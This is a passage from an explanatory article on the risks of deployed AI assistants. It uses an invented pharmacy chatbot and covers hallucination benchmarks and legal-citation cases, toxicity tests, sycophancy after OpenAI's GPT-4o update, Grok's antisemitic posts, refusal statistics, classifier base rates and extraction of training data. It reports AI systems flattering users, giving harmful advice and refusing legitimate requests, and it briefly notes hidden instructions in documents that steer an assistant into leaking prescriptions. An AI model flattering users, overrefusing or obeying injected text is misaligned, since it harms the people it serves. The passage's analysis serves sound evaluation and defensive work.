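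Ideally the penalty for a wrong answer would match the harm it does, but Kalai and colleagues consider this impractical for a general test because the harm depends on the application and its users. The invented pharmacy has only one application, so it could match penalties to harm in its own tests. It might set t at 0.99 for questions about doses, where a wrong answer would lose 99 points, and at 0.5 for questions about opening hours.

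The rule only helps if the model's confidence reliably indicates its accuracy. DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong birthdays after being told to answer only if it knew, so a sentence in the system prompt may not be enough. The explanation also rests on the arithmetic of benchmark scoring, not on an experiment that trained the same model under both rules. It shows that most of these benchmarks reward guessing, but not how much hallucination would remain if they didn't. Kalai and colleagues cite work in which post-training reduced some falsehoods, such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

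### What factuality tests measure

Dedicated hallucination tests also differ in what they count. *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (2025), from the company Giskard, tests models in English, French and Spanish. Its factuality questions test whether a model can recall verifiable facts without inventing details. Its misinformation questions contain a false claim and test whether the model challenges it. For example, a pharmacy customer might ask, "Since antibiotics cure colds, how many should I take?"

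Giskard compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. None of the newest flagship models was significantly more factual than its predecessor from 18 months earlier. Models that reason before answering were better at correcting a false claim when the question presented it as a claim to check, but they had no statistical advantage when a leading question assumed the claim was true.

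Giskard also compared the results with LM Arena ratings, which come from head-to-head comparisons between models. Highly rated models tended to be more factual, but the rating had almost no relation to whether a model challenged false premises. Giskard suggests that people may prefer models that don't contradict them. If so, a company that chose its model by popularity could end up with an assistant that accepts customers' false premises, for example by telling someone how many antibiotics to take for a cold when antibiotics don't treat colds.

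The same benchmark tests how accurately models fill in requests to tools, including whether they convert pounds to kilograms when the tool expects kilograms. A single wrong digit in such a request can disclose a stranger's prescriptions. Most developers' models had made little or no progress on this test.

The table compares how these tests treat errors and abstentions. Because the tests treat them differently, their percentages measure different things and cannot be compared directly.

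| Test | What counts as an error | How it treats "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Nine of the ten benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined | Anything other than a correct answer | Zero, the same as a wrong answer |
| Marking with a confidence threshold, as Kalai and colleagues propose | A wrong answer, which costs t/(1 − t) points | Zero, which is better than a wrong answer |
| *Phare LLM benchmark V2*, factuality | Incorrect or invented facts | The article announcing the results gives no rule |
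| *Phare LLM benchmark V2*, misinformation | Going along with a false claim in the question | The article gives no rule |
| Legal questions by Magesh and colleagues | A false statement, or a citation that does not support the statement | "Incomplete", a category separate from hallucination |

### Retrieval and its limits

Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which retrieval reduced hallucination. LexisNexis went further, advertising "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and other legal software vendors made similar claims.

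Magesh and colleagues tested three such products in spring 2024. They wrote or collected 202 legal questions and registered them publicly before the test so that they could not later pick questions to suit a result. Eighty were general questions of law, 70 depended on place or date, 30 asked for simple facts about cases, and 22 rested on a false premise. People with legal training marked every answer by hand.

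In the table, "incomplete" covers refusals and correct answers without a citation. The last column is calculated from the others and excludes incomplete answers.

| Product, spring 2024 | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of accurate and hallucinated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
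| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

All three products hallucinated less than GPT-4 without retrieval did on the same questions. Magesh and colleagues cite rates of 58% to 82% for general chatbots, but these come from an earlier study that used other questions, so the comparison with GPT-4 is fairer.

Errors occurred both in retrieving cases and in describing them. When asked about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, Lexis+ AI retrieved a real case whose plaintiff was named William Luther and attributed it to the judge. In other answers, a system retrieved the right case but described it incorrectly. Westlaw's product, for example, cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the court had held.

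Some answers were out of date. Lexis+ AI described a Californian rule on searching cars as valid law and cited the decision that had overturned it. Westlaw's product sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without naming the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software adds citations after the model has written its answer and leaves out any case with a warning flag. If so, a feature meant to avoid citing bad law removed the citation that would have led a lawyer to the error.

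Longer answers are also more likely to contain an error. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI. If each statement in an answer independently has a 98% chance of being correct, an answer with ten statements has about an 82% chance of being free of error, and one with twenty has about a 67% chance. The pharmacy assistant would give fewer wrong answers if it stated only the dose.

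These measurements are out of date because the vendors have changed their products. LexisNexis released a second version soon after the test. beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) reports that the researcher Damien Charlotin found that most of the vendors he reviewed had overclaimed and later backtracked, at least implicitly.

UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites *United States v. Farris*, which a federal appeals court decided in April 2026, as an example of hallucination by legal software that uses retrieval. According to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, the lawyer in that case had used Westlaw's CoCounsel. The case shows that the problem continued after the 2024 products, but one case can't show how often it occurs.

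Retrieval also doesn't remove the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues note that when a search finds nothing useful, right-or-wrong marking still favours guessing over admitting ignorance. The pharmacy can handle this with ordinary software that shows a dose only if retrieval has found a leaflet passage for it.

### Abstaining and checking

Ask Practical Law AI searched only a library of articles by Thomson Reuters's own lawyers, so it often had no answer. It hallucinated on about as many of the 202 questions as Lexis+ AI did, but accurately answered less than a third as many. Hallucinations made up nearly half of its accurate and hallucinated answers combined. A high refusal rate therefore does not prove that the remaining answers are reliable. A deployer needs to measure and report separately how often the assistant answers and how often those answers are wrong.

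The simplest citation check is whether a source exists. It is harder to check whether a quotation appears in it, and hardest to check whether the source supports the statement. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* reports LawDistrict's analysis of 3,609 errors in court filings. Of these, 53% were invented cases, 20% were false quotations, and 26% misrepresented real cases. Looking up every cited case would have caught about half the errors, and comparing quotations with the originals another fifth. Catching the last quarter would have required reading the decisions. Courts notice an invented case more easily than a subtle misreading, so misreadings probably make up a larger share of all errors than of recorded ones.

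Software can do the simpler checks. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools from Free Law Project for comparing AI output with court records. Models also invent the names of software packages, so a similar lookup can check a coding assistant's output. The pharmacy could extract the number of tablets from each answer and compare it with the number in the leaflet, which is easier than checking a legal argument.

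A second model can attempt the harder task of comparing a statement with its source. Suppose the pharmacy assistant writes 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and a checking model flags 80% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones. It stops 80 wrong answers and 45 right ones, leaving 125 for a pharmacist to review. Of the 875 answers that reach customers, 20 are wrong, so the error rate falls from 10% to about 2.3%. These numbers are invented, and the real ones would depend heavily on whether the two models make the same mistakes. If both learned the old limit of four tablets from similar training text, the second will approve the first one's error.

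Another possible check is to compare several answers from the same model. Kalai and colleagues cite research that uses inconsistent answers to detect hallucinations, a method that would have flagged the three different birthdays. But when a false answer is also the model's most probable one, the model may give it every time, making it look reliable.

It is hard to measure how well a checker works. Magesh and colleagues did not let legal tools check one another's answers, because the marking required close reading of the legal authorities. When a fourth person re-marked 48 answers using only the written criteria, the new marks matched the originals 85.4% of the time. This is substantial agreement, but it still leaves disagreement about roughly one answer in seven. Automated marking can also be wrong. Kalai and colleagues warn that benchmarks marked by a language model may sometimes score a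 confident wrong answer as correct.

### The Air Canada chatbot

The Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Civil Resolution Tribunal, 2024) shows what can happen when a company relies on customers to check its chatbot's answers. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's date of issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page on the same website that ruled out applications after travel.

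Moffatt bought flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back for a total of $1,630.36 and applied for the refund within the 90 days, but did not get it. In February 2023, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the link. The company argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt.

The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation. It held that the chatbot is part of Air Canada's website, that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers have no reason to check one part of a website against another. It awarded $650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the reduced fares would have cost. With interest and fees, Air Canada had to pay $812.02.

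The evidence that Air Canada's chatbot hallucinated is incomplete, although writers on AI often cite the case as an example. The conversation took place in the month ChatGPT was released, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. McMillan's *A Word of Caution*, a commentary by a Canadian law firm, notes that the decision leaves unclear whether the chatbot used AI at all. An employee may have written the wrong reply into a script. The tribunal's reasoning applies in either case, and it matters when considering citations as a remedy for hallucination. The chatbot did link to the correct page, but the link didn't prevent the mistake or excuse the company. Likewise, the invented pharmacy should not expect a link to a leaflet to correct a wrong dose for a customer who reads only the answer.

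### Invented citations in court

Lawyers have a professional duty to check their sources, but many still file invented ones. In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal judge in New York imposed a $5,000 penalty in June 2023. According to Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, two lawyers had used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the judge and the opposing side questioned the cases, the lawyers submitted what they presented as copies of the opinions. ChatGPT had written those too, and they contained more false citations. The judge penalized the lawyers for their conduct after the challenge as well as for the original mistake.

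The database has grown quickly. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) gives 149 cases for June 2025 and 690 for mid-December. Charlotin's page listed 1,455 on 17 May 2026. Vaquill reports that the count had reached 2,184 by 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States.

Each entry is a decision in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, with a few exceptions where nobody confirmed the use of AI. Many entries record only a warning, so the total is not a count of sanctions. An error rate can't be calculated from it either, because nobody knows how many filings involve AI or how many false citations go unnoticed. Among the American entries, Vaquill counted 885 involving people who represented themselves and 587 involving lawyers. Those involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023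 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October.

The most recent trend is less clear. Keckley (2026), in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, reports new research that found the number of cases worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. But Charlotin's list grew by about five cases a day both from December to May and from May to October. Both findings can be correct, since some additions to the list concern older decisions. Late discoveries may still raise the figures for the recent quarters. Even with a fall, 2026 has been the worst year so far in the United States, where Legal Reader reports 574 cases in the first half, against 526 in all of 2025.

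A separate count by the website Courtready shows no fall yet in Canada. Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026) reports 8 decisions in 2024, 104 in 2025 and 146 from January to September 2026. By 4 November the total was 284, and in 230 of these someone had cited cases that do not exist.

Judges have made the same mistake. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a temporary order in which a federal court in Mississippi cited a non-existent appeal decision, quoted invented passages of a statute and relied on declarations by fictitious people. The court explained that a law clerk had used an AI tool, and it called the errors clerical. In October 2026 the appeals court cancelled the injunction and ordered the case transferred to another judge.

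## Toxic output and harmful advice

Toxic output is abusive, hateful, threatening or sexually degrading text. Harmful advice is guidance likely to injure a person who follows it. Neither has to be false, so checks for hallucination can miss both.

Suppose a customer asks a pharmacy's AI assistant what to take for a sore back, and it suggests ibuprofen at the dose in the leaflet. This answer is sound for most adults but dangerous for a customer who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, because the two medicines together can cause serious bleeding. Software that compares the dose with the leaflet will pass the answer in both cases. If the assistant had insulted the customer instead, anyone could have seen the fault without knowing who the customer was.

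### Judging text and judging advice

A toxicity test can score a reply r on its own with a function t(r), but a test of advice has to measure L(r, u), the harm that the reply does to a particular user u.

Text alone is not always enough to judge toxicity either. Perspective API, a widely used scoring tool, defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. People disagree about which comments fit this definition. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) states that a labeller's identity affects the label, and that such tools overestimate toxicity in African American English and in harmless sentences such as "I'm a gay man". Still, two readers can discuss whether a sentence is abusive from the sentence alone, but they need more than the text to discuss whether the ibuprofen answer is harmful.

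In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) measured how much the safety of a model's advice depends on the user. They put general questions about health and money to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People with professional experience in the two fields wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium and high vulnerability, based on factors such as debt, chronic illness and isolation. Another model, o3, then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for each profile. The answers were rated about 5 ("safe") for a generic user, but about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable users.

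An average can hide a difference like this. If an answer deserves a 6 for 990 customers and a 1 for the ten who take warfarin, its average rating is 5.95.

Kempermann and colleagues tested whether users could close the gap by describing their circumstances. They added one, three or five personal details to each question and collected new answers. With these details, the rating for highly vulnerable users rose to almost 4, still about a point below the generic rating. The choice of details made no significant difference, partly because the details users said they would mention were mostly the ones professionals considered important.

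The size of the gap is uncertain because no experts checked o3's ratings. A model may lower its rating just because it has read a list of someone's troubles. The direction of the gap is easier to believe because it was the same for all three models and both subjects.

The pharmacy's assistant has access to more information about a customer than a general chatbot does. If the customer has logged in and collects warfarin from the chain, the lookup tool can find the prescription. It won't show that a customer gets warfarin elsewhere, or is seven months pregnant and should therefore avoid ibuprofen. A pharmacist would ask about such things before recommending anything, and the chain can make the assistant do the same.

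### Toxicity learned from training text

Models learn abuse from the text they train on. To measure this, Gehman and colleagues took 100,000 sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and cut each in half. They gave the first half to five models, of which GPT-3 was the largest, and had each model write 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens. Perspective scored every continuation from 0 to 1. The main measure, expected maximum toxicity, takes the highest of the 25 scores for each prompt and averages these maximums over the set of prompts P:

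expected maximum toxicity = (1/|P|) × Σ max(t(c₁), …, t(c₂₅)), summed over the prompts in P

If 24 continuations score 0.05 and one scores 0.9, the maximum is 0.9, but the average is 0.084. The measure reflects the worst reply that 25 customers would get if they all sent the same message without trying to provoke the model. A second measure, toxicity probability, is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores 0.5 or more. GPT-3 had an expected maximum of 0.52 and a toxicity probability of 50% for non-toxic prompts, and 0.75 and 87% for toxic prompts.

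Both measures rise with the number of continuations. GPT-2 had a toxicity probability of 48% with 25 continuations per non-toxic prompt. If every continuation had the same independent chance of being toxic, that chance would be about 2.6%, and the toxicity probability over ten continuations would be 23%. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024), a multilingual test, uses the same two measures with ten continuations, so its results are not comparable with the older ones. It also reports the average toxicity over all continuations.

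Gehman and colleagues tested the influence of training text by training GPT-2 further on different material. They also tried methods that leave the model unchanged but alter how the software picks tokens.

| Version of GPT-2 | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 48% | 88% |
| Further training on toxic text | 77% | 96% |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 23% | 59% |
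| List of banned words | 43% | 81% |
| Steering by a toxicity classifier during writing (PPLM) | 17% | 49% |

Banning swearwords and slurs helped little, because a sentence can be abusive without them. Steering appears to have worked best, but it took 14 seconds per text instead of 0.2, so the researchers drew only ten continuations per prompt. Drawing fewer continuations lowers the figure even if steering has no effect. On the rough assumption above, unchanged GPT-2 would have scored about 23% with ten.

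A model's toxicity depends on its prompt as well as its training text. One of the five models, set to write like Wikipedia, was clearly less toxic than the others when it wrote without a prompt, but nearly as toxic when prompted with half-sentences from the web.

All these models are far less capable than current ones, and they only continued text. Today's assistants have had safety training, which makes unprovoked abuse much rarer, but later stages of training can introduce new faults.

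### Training that rewards agreement

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or please users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. In reinforcement learning, the developer scores answers using a weighted sum of several reward signals. A signal based on what users like can reward agreement.

Suppose a customer writes that he feels well and wants to stop his blood pressure tablets. One answer tells him to speak to his doctor first, and another congratulates him on listening to his body. A signal for accuracy and safety gives the cautious answer 0.8 and the agreeable one 0.5, while a signal based on users' ratings gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight w and the other signal has weight 1 − w, the totals are:

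cautious answer: 0.8 − 0.4w

agreeable answer: 0.5 + 0.4w

Training favours the agreeable answer once w exceeds 0.375. These scores are invented, but OpenAI described a similar shift after it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, which ChatGPT used at the time.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says it released the update over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI responded by changing the system prompt on 27 April, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It first explained that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, as quoted in the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). Its longer account of 2 May describes a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this signal, together with other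 changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It calls this an early assessment and says each change had looked beneficial by itself.

Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' opinions. A user trial is poorly suited to finding sycophancy because the people judging the answers are the ones being flattered. The thumbs-up ratings used in training had the same weakness.

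OpenAI says the safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, although it also tested answers on subjects such as suicide and health. It had no release test for sycophancy, and it used its measurements of hallucination and deception mostly to track progress. After the withdrawal, it promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release.

### Changed instructions and software

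A deployer can also introduce harmful behaviour without retraining the model. Researchers built the chatbot Tessa to help prevent eating disorders, with funding from the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity. In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had had an eating disorder, asked Tessa how it supported people like her. It soon gave her weight-loss tips, including a weekly target and a daily calorie limit. According to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), she said the advice might sound harmless to most people, but that a focus on weight loss fuels an eating disorder.

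NEDA took Tessa offline on 30 May, less than 24 hours after Maxwell sent the charity screenshots. *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot* (Morris, 2023) reported that the shutdown came less than a week after NEDA announced plans to replace its helpline staff with the chatbot. NEDA later said people had conflated two separate decisions.

The version of Tessa that the researchers tested could only give prewritten replies. In 2022 Cass, the company that ran it, added a feature that used a generative model to write new ones. Cass's chief executive told reporters the change was part of NEDA's contract, while NEDA's chief executive said the charity had never heard of it and would not have approved it. The new feature doesn't explain every complaint. In October 2022 another specialist reported that Tessa was urging her to eat "healthy" snacks, and Cass said those words came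 from a script, though the original researchers denied writing them. Prewritten replies can also be wrong for their audience, but someone can read them all before release.

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is a clear recent example of a change in instructions leading to toxic output. On 8 July 2025, it posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler on X, and called itself "MechaHitler". According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update to software outside the model had restored old instructions at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, and they stayed live for 16 hours. The team removed pieces of the instructions and compared the results. It blamed lines that told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone and context of a post, and to keep its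 replies engaging.

If a thread already contained hate speech, the instruction to match its tone made Grok likely to produce more. This explanation comes from xAI alone, though the company ran experiments to reach it. Users could exploit this behavior, and Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". But Engadget reports that some replies contained Nazi references that nobody had prompted. xAI said on the day of the posts that it had acted to ban hate speech before Grok posts it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025).

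In both cases, people had changed something other than the model's training, and outsiders noticed the harmful replies. The pharmacy chain should therefore repeat its tests whenever the developer, a supplier or its own staff changes any part of the assistant.

### Long conversations

Safeguards can also weaken without any change to the model. OpenAI admitted in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. ChatGPT may direct someone to a crisis line when they first mention suicide, but after many messages give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI doesn't explain the mechanism in detail. One plausible contributor is that earlier messages stay in the context, so after a long, intimate exchange the model is more likely to reply in the same manner. Most tests consist of a single question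 and answer, so they would miss this.

A question that looks ordinary on its own may mean something different if the user mentioned despair earlier in the conversation. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training the model to connect the two. When the warning signs are in separate conversations, another model writes short "safety summaries" that ChatGPT can use later. OpenAI keeps these summaries for a limited time and uses them only for serious concerns.

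In OpenAI's internal tests on long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases involving suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases involving danger to others. Across separate conversations, the gains for GPT-5.5 Instant were 39% and 52%. The announcement doesn't include starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean that safe responses rose from 20% to 30%, leaving 70% unsafe, or from 60% to 90%, leaving 10% unsafe.

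The summaries can contain errors, which could make later replies needlessly guarded. They scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy. The summaries are also sensitive records that the company has to protect.

### Measuring harmful advice

Current tests check whether a model responds acceptably to risky questions. *Phare LLM benchmark V2* includes questions about disordered eating, substance misuse, self-harm and medical problems that need a professional. All the models tested were fairly robust, and Anthropic's were nearly perfect. Larger models and those that reason before answering did better, except for two Mistral reasoning models, which did worse than the company's non-reasoning ones. Models gave harmful guidance more often in French and Spanish than in English, though the gap is narrowing.

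*Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2025) pairs 157 user profiles, covering medical conditions and criminal records, with 1,507 requests that are harmless from most people but risky from the person in the profile. One example is an order for beer from someone with alcohol use disorder. Given both the profile and the request, the 18 models tested, including three classifiers, refused only 18.6% of these requests on average. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refused 63.8%.

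The models in this second test are older, but the questions also differ. A model can recognise a dangerous diet from the request alone, whereas the beer order is risky only when combined with the profile. The pharmacy's ibuprofen problem is like the beer order, so a good result on Phare would not show that the assistant handles it.

In and colleagues count only a refusal as safe, which is a poor standard for a pharmacy because a customer on warfarin who asks about ibuprofen needs to hear why the combination is dangerous and what else might help. Some of the refusals they require are also debatable. For example, they treat selling margarita ingredients to a person with depression as a risk to prevent, though many people would find the refusal insulting.

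Developers can also measure what happens in real use. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) estimated how many users show signs of crisis and compared an updated GPT-5 with the previous version. OpenAI had released the update on 3 October, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The last column gives the share of replies to difficult test conversations that an automated grader rated as complying with OpenAI's policy.

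| Possible sign | Users in a given week | Messages | Acceptable replies in tests, before and after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 27%, then 92% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15%, explicit signs of planning or intent | 0.05%, explicit or implicit signs of thoughts or intent | 77%, then 91% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 50%, then 97% |

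Among a million weekly users, 0.15% is 1,500 people. The three groups overlap, so the rows cannot be added. The estimates don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, since people in distress use ChatGPT just as they use other services.

OpenAI chose the test conversations because models were likely to fail on them, so a score of 91% does not mean that 9% of replies to suicidal users are bad. OpenAI estimates that the update cut unsatisfactory replies in real traffic by 65% to 80%, depending on the subject, but does not say how common they were before.

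The automated grader applies OpenAI's own policy, so a score of 97% measures how well the model follows that policy. Some clinicians would mark the same replies differently. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies and found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones from the new model than from GPT-4o. When clinicians judged the same reply, they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

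### Content classifiers and the base rate

A content classifier estimates how likely a text is to belong to a forbidden category. The developer trains it on human-labelled examples, and the deployer sets a threshold above which the application blocks the text, sends it to a reviewer or adds a helpline number. Perspective, a toxicity classifier, was trained on comments from Wikipedia and news sites. In a test, it gave a toxic comment a higher score than a non-toxic one in 97% of random pairs. It was less accurate on machine-written text. Gehman and colleagues agreed with its judgement on 88 of 100 web documents but only 80 of 100 texts by GPT-2.

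Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when harmful messages are rare. Suppose the pharmacy assistant receives 1,000,000 messages, of which 1,000 are harmful. If the classifier detects 95% of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 1% of the others, it flags 950 harmful messages and 9,990 harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 9,990 | 10,940 |
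| Not flagged | 50 | 989,010 | 989,060 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 alarms are right, or about 9%. In general, if π is the share of messages that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate:

share of alarms that are right = dπ / (dπ + f(1 − π))

Even if the classifier caught every harmful message, the share of alarms that are correct would rise only from 8.7% to 9.1%. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. Raising the threshold lowers that rate but also lets more harmful messages through. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that its classifiers had sometimes underestimated how serious a text was and failed to block it.

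A second check on the flagged messages can reduce false alarms. If it keeps 90% of the true alarms and 5% of the false ones, reviewers receive 855 harmful messages and about 500 harmless ones, so 63% of the messages they receive are harmful. However, the two checks together miss 145 harmful messages, compared with 50 for the first check alone. This calculation assumes that the second check works as well on messages the first check wrongly flagged as it does on others.

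The base rate also affects estimates of how common a problem is. Take a sign of crisis that appears in 0.05% of messages, with the same classifier. It would flag 1.047% of all messages, about 20 times the true share. An analyst who knows d and f can correct for this:

π = (share flagged − f) / (d − f)

With the correct values, the formula gives 0.05%. If the analyst believes the false-alarm rate is 0.98% when it is really 1%, the formula gives about 0.07%. Small measurement errors can thus change an estimate by 40%, which is why OpenAI warns that its figures may change materially as its methods improve.

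Reading the text more accurately won't solve the problem of advice that is dangerous for only some people. In and colleagues tested three versions of Llama Guard, a family of harmful-content classifiers. The classifiers flagged between 4% and 6% of the requests that the user's profile made risky. When the researchers replaced the profile with that of a healthy adult without a criminal record, the classifiers flagged between 6% and 14%. They were no better than chance at spotting the risky cases. These figures are for ordinary requests, and deliberately disguised requests cause further errors.

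### False refusals

A false refusal occurs when an application refuses a legitimate request because it resembles a forbidden one. If the pharmacy in the example above blocked every flagged message, it would block 9,990 harmless messages along with 950 harmful ones. One of the harmless messages might be from a parent asking about the signs of an overdose because a child has swallowed some tablets. Refusing to answer could cause an injury, so a false refusal can also be a safety failure.

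To measure false refusals, In and colleagues paired 429 requests from their collection with harmless profiles. The table shows five of the 18 models. The second column is calculated from the share of harmless requests that each model fulfilled.

| Model | Refused, harmless profile | Refused, risky profile |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.5% | 63.8% |
| GPT-4o | 20.0% | 31.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.2% | 7.4% |
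| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.1% | 18.4% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 38.0% | 17.2% |
| Average of all 18 models | 18.4% | 18.6% |

On average, the models refused about as often whether the profile made the request harmless or risky. The two sets of requests differed in size, so the comparison is inexact, but the profile had little effect on most models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did respond to the profile, but it also refused almost a third of the harmless requests. Gemma 2 27B refused more harmless requests than risky ones, so a model that refuses often is not necessarily safe.

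To rank the models, In and colleagues take the harmonic mean of the share of risky requests refused (S) and the share of harmless requests fulfilled (H), which is 2SH/(S + H). A model that refuses everything has S = 100% and H = 0%, so it scores zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 50%. The researchers also found that asking a model to reason step by step improved its handling of risky profiles.

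These rates do not apply to ordinary traffic, because the researchers chose requests that would be risky coming from some users. Most of a pharmacy's messages are about opening hours and deliveries, and few models would refuse them. The models tested also date from 2024 or earlier. For newer ones, OpenAI reported in May 2026 that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without safety summaries. This result is reassuring about everyday chats, but it doesn't measure how often the model refuses legitimate questions about medicines or self-harm.

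Developers have also tried to avoid the choice between answering and refusing. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give "safe completions", which provide as much help as is safe and leave out dangerous detail. If a customer asks how many tablets would be dangerous, a safe completion could give the warning signs and an emergency number, which would help both a person in crisis and a worried parent.

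## Extraction of sensitive data

Someone with no right to an application's data can extract it from the model's weights (its parameters), the context, or the systems the application reaches through tools. The table applies this to the invented pharmacy assistant.

| Store | What could leak from the pharmacy assistant (invented) | Cause | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | A patient's letter that the developer collected from a website | Training stored the text in the model | Leave the letter out of the training text, or limit its influence |
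| Context | The system prompt, or a passage from another customer's complaint | The model can repeat whatever it reads | Leave out anything the user may not see |
| Connected systems | A customer's prescriptions, sent to an outsider | The model follows instructions hidden in a document | Check tool requests and outgoing data with ordinary software |

### How a model memorises text

A model has memorised a passage if it gives the passage an unusually high probability because the passage was in its training text. Extracting the passage means getting the model to write it out. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues point out in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) that a model can memorise a passage even if no prompt reliably gets the model to write it out.

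Pre-training encourages memorisation because it lowers the average of −log P(x₁ … xₙ) over the training text. For any one passage, this loss reaches its minimum of zero when the model has memorised the passage and predicts every token with certainty. A model can memorise a few documents word for word even if its average loss over millions of training documents is barely lower than its loss on new text. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) explain that many researchers expected large models to memorise very little, because developers train them on so much text, often in a single pass, that the two losses are close. For OpenAI's GPT-2, the difference was only about 10%.

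Models are more likely to memorise passages that are repeated in their training text. Training on each further copy can raise the probability the model gives each token, and small gains multiply across the passage. If a model gives every token in a 50-token passage a probability of 90%, it will write the whole passage in about 0.5% of tries. At 99% per token, it will do so in about 60% of tries. Larger models also memorise more, probably because they have more parameters to store the details of particular passages.

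Estimates of how much of their training text models memorise range from 0.1% to 10%, according to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026). *Quantifying memorization across neural language models* reports that GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, memorised at least 1% of its training text.

### Early attacks on training text

Carlini and colleagues showed in 2020 that an outsider could extract training text without knowing what was in it. They generated 600,000 samples of 256 tokens each with GPT-2, according to a blog post on the study quoted in *Extracting Personal Information from Large Language Models Like GPT-2* (Schneier, 2021). They then looked for samples that were much more probable under GPT-2 than under a reference, such as a second language model. Any good model will give a common phrase a high probability, but a string of random characters should be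 improbable unless it was in the model's training data.

The researchers selected 1,800 samples to check and, with OpenAI's help, confirmed that 604 contained text copied exactly from the training data. For the best combination of methods, the share was 67%. The copied text included chat logs, computer code, and one person's name, address, email address, phone number and fax number. Some of it had appeared in only one training document.

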